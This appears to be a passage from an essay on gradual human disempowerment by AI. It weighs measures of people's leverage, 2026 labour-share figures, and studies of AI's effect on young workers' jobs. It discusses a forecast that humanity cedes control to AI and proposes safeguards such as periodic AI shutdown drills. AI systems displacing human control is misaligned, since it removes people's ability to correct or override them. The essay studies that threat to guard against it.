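*Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies individual users, examining real conversations for signs that a chatbot is distorting a person's beliefs, values or actions. It distinguishes this from the more permanent and structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The two may be connected, since people who rely on a chatbot's judgement may be worse at noticing what they are losing. But someone can think for herself and still lack leverage because she has nothing to withhold that others need.

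| Measure | Does it track leverage? |
|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP or of popular culture | No, only AI use |
| Labour's share of income | Loosely, since pay and the power to disrupt can differ |
| Complexity of laws | Only indirectly, through people's ability to follow what the state is doing |
| Share of decisions that AI makes | Only if we also know whether people can reverse them |
| Who can settle a decision together | Yes, if the humans use their own judgement |
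| Planted mistakes that reviewers catch and correct | Yes, for decisions that humans are supposed to check |
| How far policy changes when people object | Yes, but only a careful study can measure it |

### What the latest figures show

American workers received 52.7 per cent of business output outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Their share was 66.2 per cent in late 1960, according to Phillips (2026) in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*.

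A broader measure, which covers the whole economy but counts only employees' pay and benefits, fell to 49.6 per cent of national income in the same quarter. If the rest of the year is similar, 2026 will be the only year since 1929 in which employees received less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that corporate profits reached a record share.

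Most of the fall in labour's share happened before ChatGPT existed, although it looks like the change Kulveit and colleagues feared, since they had described the share as remarkably stable at around 60 per cent for over a century. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) puts the share at 60 to 65 per cent from the Second World War until early this century, and Phillips shows it mostly between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the economist Gregory Daco also thinks the economy's recent productivity gains predate AI.

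Labour's share of income is also only a rough guide to leverage. The people who run a country's power grid earn a tiny part of its income, but they could stop most of its economy.

The best evidence on jobs comes from payroll records covering millions of American workers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no sign that AI was displacing workers across the economy. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, while it grew by about 10 per cent in less exposed jobs. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones, compared with 15 per cent a year earlier.

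Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The losses were concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks, and in jobs that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures. Employment of experienced workers rose in jobs that depend on knowledge gained through practice.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all of this. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the trends began before people widely used generative AI. The gap is also larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. But it remains when they exclude technology companies, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain.

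Several studies have found little effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in exposed occupations to official records, and found in 2025 that chatbots had made almost no difference to their earnings or hours, ruling out average effects of more than about 2 per cent. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers found only a small and statistically insignificant gap in unemployment between exposed and unexposed workers. Young people could still have suffered a real loss, since they make up a small part of the workforce.

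Employers seem to have reduced young people's jobs mainly by hiring fewer of them. If that continues, it matters for the dependence claim, because people who were never hired have no work to withhold and usually no union. AI could then reduce workers' leverage without any mass layoff to set off a backlash. For now, though, most experienced workers have kept their jobs and most of their power to disrupt.

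### Would decisive evidence arrive in time?

Studies of the coal mines, the Virginian protests and the county budgets could start now, because each already has a history to examine. The more direct tests can't start until AI has replaced many people. American union contracts often last three years or more, so a researcher who began in 2027 and compared two rounds of talks might have no answer until 2033. That would be soon enough if people kept most of their leverage for decades, but not if they lost it within a few years.

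*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not detect subtle losses of control until they have given up their authority. It suggests following the same systems over many years and using forecasting methods to spot a decline early. That would help, but the most decisive evidence would be a government that no longer needed its people and ignored them, and by then it would be too late to act on that evidence.

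Few forecasts bear on the question. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrew Critch estimated a 50 per cent chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, with four-fifths of that probability falling between 2030 and 2040. This is one person's judgement about the final outcome, and it doesn't separate the failure of strikes and elections from other causes. It would be more useful to forecast something that can be checked soon, such as whether unions in the most exposed jobs will win fewer of their demands by 2030.

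Governments don't need decisive evidence to take cheap precautions. A safeguard that costs £1 billion is worth having if there is more than a 2 per cent chance that it will prevent a £50 billion loss. Keeping enough trained staff to run the tax office, or requiring humans to command the police, probably meets that test already. A freeze on AI's share of paid work would cost far more, since it could delay new medicines and make a country poorer, so it should require much stronger evidence.

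Some early signs would justify moving towards the expensive measures. The clearest would be employers using AI to maintain most of their output during strikes, and politicians then showing no interest in helping the strikers. Another would be governments replacing large numbers of police and soldiers before anyone had decided who could make the machines refuse an order. A wider employment gap for young people would be a weaker sign, because it would show that AI is reducing the need for some workers but not that anyone has stopped listening to them.

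Calm and economic growth shouldn't reassure anyone much. It would be more reassuring if a government made an expensive concession to people whose work it no longer needed, or enforced a limit on AI against a company that provided much of its revenue. Moon and Boudreaux also recommend testing whether organisations could put humans back in charge. A tax office could switch off its AI for a week each year. If the staff couldn't cope, managers would find out while they could still hire and train more people.
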